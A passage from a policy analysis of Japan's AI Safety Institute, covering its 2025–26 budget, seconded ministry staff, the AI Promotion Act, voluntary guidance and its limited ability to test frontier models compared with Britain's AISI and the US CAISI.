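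### More money and borrowed officials

Japan's supplementary budget for the 2025 fiscal year included ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute, 23 times the amount in the previous year's supplementary budget. That is about £44 million at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used for AISI's first budget, or two-thirds of AISI's annual funding. But the money is a one-off, and part of it pays another institute to research the safety of robots that work alongside people.

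In December 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for an institute of 200 people, like Britain's. The Cabinet Office plans a slower expansion, to 60 people in the 2026 fiscal year and 100 by 2028. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Government of Japan, 2026), from July, still called for more technical recruits.

Ministries are supposed to supply some of the new staff. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office began asking them for 13 officials, most of them fairly junior, for one or two years each. They would make up just over a fifth of a 60-person institute.

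| Planned work | Officials |
|---|---|
| Guidelines for sectors such as health and finance, data quality and certification | 5 |
| Running the organisation | 3 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Work with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Surveying how people use AI | 1 |

The plan's most lasting benefit may be that secondees return to the health or finance ministry knowing what a model test can show. Only three of the 13 would work on security, so they won't give the institute many testers, and it is hiring researchers separately. The ruling party's digital policy group wanted the institute to be free to pay those researchers more than civil servants, as AISI can.

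The preparation of this plan is a good example of a government using its experts. In March 2026 officials questioned four of the national research bodies, and they summarised the main comments in the draft. Participants asked for clear priorities and for a regular forum where the research bodies could speak frankly, which officials promised in the draft. Outsiders can therefore compare the request with the response, although the consultation was about the institute's organisation and not an AI model.

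### Guidance and the AI Promotion Act

Japan passed its AI law, usually called the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025, more than a year after it founded the institute. The law took full effect in September 2025. It encourages AI development, relies on companies to cooperate, and contains no fines. Article 16 lets the government study cases in which AI harms people's rights and advise those involved, and Article 18 requires a national AI plan.

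The institute fits this approach because its guidance is also voluntary. It has published guides on what to check in an AI system, how to attack one to find its weaknesses, and how to manage data. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* notes that the institute is not a regulator and issues no fines or approvals. It plans to give technical help with Article 16 studies of problems such as deepfakes.

Japan's institute and the economy ministry jointly run the study group that updates the government's AI guidelines for business, which reached version 1.2 in March 2026. The communications ministry's AI security subcommittee used the institute's survey of known attacks on AI systems as reference material at its first meeting. Neither example proves the institute changed a rule, but in both cases its staff or their work reached officials who were still working on the policy.

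Much less is on record about frontier models. Japan's institute has helped lead joint tests with its foreign counterparts, including one on evaluating models in different languages. The tests were mainly meant to improve testing methods, so they didn't give ministers a verdict on a new model. The institute's October 2025 agreement with Anthropic covers the exchange of information and good practice on evaluation (Japan AI Safety Institute, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました*, 2025). The published summary includes no promise of access to unreleased models.

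Japan's July AI plan assigns the institute to evaluate frontier models, including their hacking abilities. It also directs the government to "establish mechanisms" that connect evaluation results to rules, guidelines and ministries' work. More than two years after founding the institute, Japan was still planning how to get test results to decision-makers.

Kashiwa City (2026) posted a Japanese notice about Claude Mythos online. The notice appears to cite the evaluation by Britain's AISI. Japanese officials could reasonably act on the British result, and repeating the test might have wasted time. But they depended on AISI getting access to the model and choosing to publish, and AISI didn't get access to Mythos 5.1 before that model's release.

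In November 2026 France hosted an international meeting on AI safety and security. Canada signed the resulting declaration, as did developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Canada's Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Japan's prime minister, Takaichi, called for closer cooperation on AI safety but did not sign (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*). The public accounts of these decisions don't mention advice from either country's institute.

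### Whether the host body is the problem

Putting the institute inside an existing agency doesn't by itself explain Japan's difficulties, because CAISI also sits inside an older agency and still tests frontier models. CAISI isn't clearly much bigger than the Japanese institute, either. The Cabinet Office put CAISI's staff at about 30, using 2024 figures, while the Japanese institute's annual report gave a figure of about 60 for its own.

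The US CAISI has its own team of testers and early access to models. Japan's institute had neither when the Cabinet Office assessed it. Its 31 staff included people with other posts, and the specialists it needed worked for laboratories it couldn't direct. Canada relies even more on outside experts, paying researchers whom the government doesn't employ.

Spreading the work across existing public bodies lets Canada and Japan draw on language specialists, roboticists and university researchers who would never move to a small government office. AISI and CAISI, for example, are unlikely to do Japanese-language testing as well as Japan can. A loose network may be enough for writing guidance, but examining a frontier model takes a team that can work on nothing else for a few weeks, a secure computer and a developer willing to cooperate.

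Japan now has the money to find out whether its network can produce such a team. Under the Cabinet Office's timetable, the institute is due to build a testing environment during the fiscal year ending in March 2027, and then test whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons. If it still can't run those tests by then, lack of money will be a much less convincing explanation.
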